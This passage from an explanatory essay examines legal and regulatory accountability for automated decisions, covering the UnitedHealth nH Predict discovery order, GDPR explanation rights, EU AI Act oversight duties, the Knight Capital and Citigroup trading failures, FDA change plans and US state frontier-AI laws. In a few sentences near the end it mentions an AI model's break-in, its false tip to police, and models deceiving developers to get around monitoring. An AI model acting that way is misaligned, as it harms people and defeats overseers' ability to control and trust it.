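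In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota decided what the company had to disclose (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | Its source code and rules |
| The names of the people who designed and approved it | The data and medical guidelines behind it |
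| Documents from the company's AI Review Board, and its members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Documents about government investigations of its use | The company's overall revenue and profits |

The judge excluded the code because it was irrelevant to a claim for breach of contract, not because it was a trade secret. The families need to show who or what made the decisions. Instructions and performance reviews might show how closely staff followed the code's predictions, but the code itself could not. An investigation by the news organisation STAT, cited by Cofone, found that managers set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. If that applied to each patient, it would allow a difference of less than five hours on a predicted stay of 20 days. The order also covers documents from 2017, two years before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict,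 so the families can look for changes in the company's practices.

Cofone argues that simple performance figures would have exposed the problem years earlier. A US Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it adopted the software. According to the lawsuit, about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. These figures are alarming, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. If there were 100,000 denials, 200 appeals and 180 reversals, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so someone would have to review a random sample of the unappealed denials to estimate the rate.

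Litigation is also slow. The order came more than two years after the families sued, and in May the *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to comply with it. Meanwhile, a patient deciding whether to appeal a denial cannot see these documents.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that rely solely on automated processing. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after software at the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that, according to the Austrian court, suggested she was creditworthy.

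The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2025. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must faithfully describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so a plausible account of some other calculation is not enough. It must also be short and easy to understand. A company cannot satisfy the law by handing over a complex formula, and it cannot refuse to explain because its system is too complex.

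The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. For an invented lender that accepts scores of 60 or more, such an explanation might look like this:

| Change to the applicant's data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | Refused |
| €200 more monthly income | 58 | Refused |
| Two more years at the same address | 61 | Accepted |
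| One fewer unpaid bill | 66 | Accepted |

A company could produce this table for a neural network that nobody understands by running it again with different inputs. The law can therefore give people useful explanations without waiting for researchers to make networks interpretable. The table provides much of what Vaassen wanted, although a change that is easy for one person may be impossible for another. For example, a homeowner can usually stay at the same address for two more years, but a tenant may not be able to.

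This kind of explanation is less useful for exposing decisions made on forbidden grounds, because the company chooses which changes to include. An expert appointed by the Austrian court listed sex and date of birth among the kinds of data that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose if it had used them. The invented table would not show whether either affected the result.

If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. In 2022, Vaassen worried that people would in practice lose their right to an explanation if they had to dispute trade secrets case by case. CK's experience partly supports this concern. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but she was still trying to enforce that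 ruling when the case reached the EU's judges.

Vaassen also warned that a company could avoid the GDPR's duties by involving a person in the decision, however slightly. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring agency, when it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that amendments to the GDPR are under negotiation, so the rules may change again.

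### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act also regulates how companies design and operate systems. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The Act calls whoever designs such a system the "provider" and whoever operates it the "deployer".

| Subject | Who is responsible | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Article 12) | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life |
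| Transparency (Article 13) | Provider | Deployers can interpret the output and have instructions that describe the system's limits |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | People can monitor, override and stop the system |
| Operation (Article 26) | Deployer | Competent people supervise it, logs last at least six months, and affected people know about it |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployer | Affected people can learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

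The first four of these were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer that starts using hiring software in November 2027 could keep using it for years without meeting these requirements.

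Article 86 is in a different part of the act, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general starting date of August 2, 2026, did not change. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027, so people probably cannot use it yet. Once it takes effect, it will fill a gap in the GDPR. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output", so a company cannot avoid it by having a person make the final choice.

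Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, supervisors must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly, but they don't have to know why it produced that output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Two people comparing the same blurred photographs may well make the same mistake, which would make the second check less useful. If their errors were independent and each missed one false match in five, both would miss only one in 25.

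Providers must also enable supervisors to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address the causes of the bias, which include a system's design and the setting in which people use it. A warning in the instructions will not help much if a supervisor has eight seconds for each case. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give supervisors training, authority and "the necessary support", but it sets no minimum time for reviewing each case.

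The 2026 amendment also strengthened enforcement by allowing the EU's AI Office to order companies to provide access and explanations and to retain data for systems within its remit. These powers help when a company withholds information, but not when nobody can explain what the system did.

### Knight Capital and limits on trading

Trading software often acts too quickly for anyone to approve each order, so financial regulators rely heavily on limits. Since 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its controls were inadequate. The SEC later reconstructed what happened:

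1. Knight's order-routing program still contained Power Peg, a function that the company had stopped using in 2003. A change to the code in 2005 had left Power Peg unable to tell when it had filled an order.
2. In 2012 engineers wrote a new function and reused the software switch that had once activated Power Peg.
3. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.
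4. When the market opened, the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server. It kept sending orders to the market on behalf of customers whose orders it had already filled.
5. Engineers looking for the cause removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made Power Peg run there too.

Before trading began, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. The company had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the positions reached about $6.65 billion. An enforced limit would have stopped most of this trading before anyone understood the cause.

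The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013 and faulted its procedures for testing and installing code. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require trading firms to test their algorithms, set limits on orders, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. The rules also require a firm's compliance staff to know in general terms how its algorithms work and to stay in contact with people who know the details.

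Automatic limits reduced the damage from a trading error at Citigroup in 2022, even though they were too loose, while the warnings depended on someone reading them. A trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion, and the rest went to an algorithm that sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had dismissed a pop-up window containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

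### Approving changes to medical software in advance

A fixed limit is harder to set for software that diagnoses disease, especially if its maker keeps retraining it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review significant changes to a medical device, but a new application for every update would make frequent improvement impractical. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will carry out and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes may include updates that the software makes automatically.

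Suppose a program finds 90% of strokes in a set of brain scans. Its plan might allow the maker to retrain it on scans from new machines, as long as each new version still finds at least 90% in a separate test. If a version passes, the maker can put it into use without another application. The maker would still need to apply for a version that also looks for tumours, however well it performed, because the plan does not cover that use.

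The FDA can approve such a plan even if no one can read the network's reasoning, but the plan is only as reliable as its tests. If the test set contains 300 strokes, a version whose true detection rate is only 88% has about a one-in-six chance of passing by luck. Such an error becomes more likely if the maker tries several versions on the same scans and keeps the one that passes. Gallego's search loops similarly produced programs that worked only on their tests.

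### Three state laws for frontier developers

Some American states have begun to regulate the companies that develop the most capable AI models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the main duties.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
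| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers write their own safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and reduce serious risks, so these laws mostly hold them to standards they chose themselves. Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers.

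The reporting deadlines are much shorter than OpenAI's delay in warning the Australian government about the Medicare breach. However, California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover that breach or Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so it would not have made Anthropic find the false tip any sooner.

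### Do these duties work?

Most of these laws do not require anyone to understand how a system reaches its decisions. The GDPR comes closest because it requires someone to establish what procedure the company used, but a table of alternative results may be enough. The AI Act and the EU's trading rules require supervisors or compliance staff to have a general understanding. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require documents and reports, and New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to publish a calculation.

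Records are useful only if they still exist when someone needs them. The AI Act's minimum of six months would not have been enough for the break-in by a Claude model in January 2026, which Anthropic found in August, or for the families suing UnitedHealth over practices that began in 2019. (The act lets deployers keep logs for longer and expects the period to suit the system's purpose.)

A duty to appoint a supervisor is easy to check but does not guarantee useful supervision. People in Yan's experiment let through many unrequested actions even when they had to approve every action. The judge in Loomis's case had far more authority and training than those participants, but no way to check the score.

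The evidence for limits is better, because investigators can compare what a control blocked with what got through, as they did at Citigroup. Even so, the American rule on trading limits had been in force for a year when Knight failed to follow it. There is little evidence for the newer duties. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems have not taken effect, and California's law has applied for less than a year. New York City's hiring law is older, but the city has enforced it poorly.
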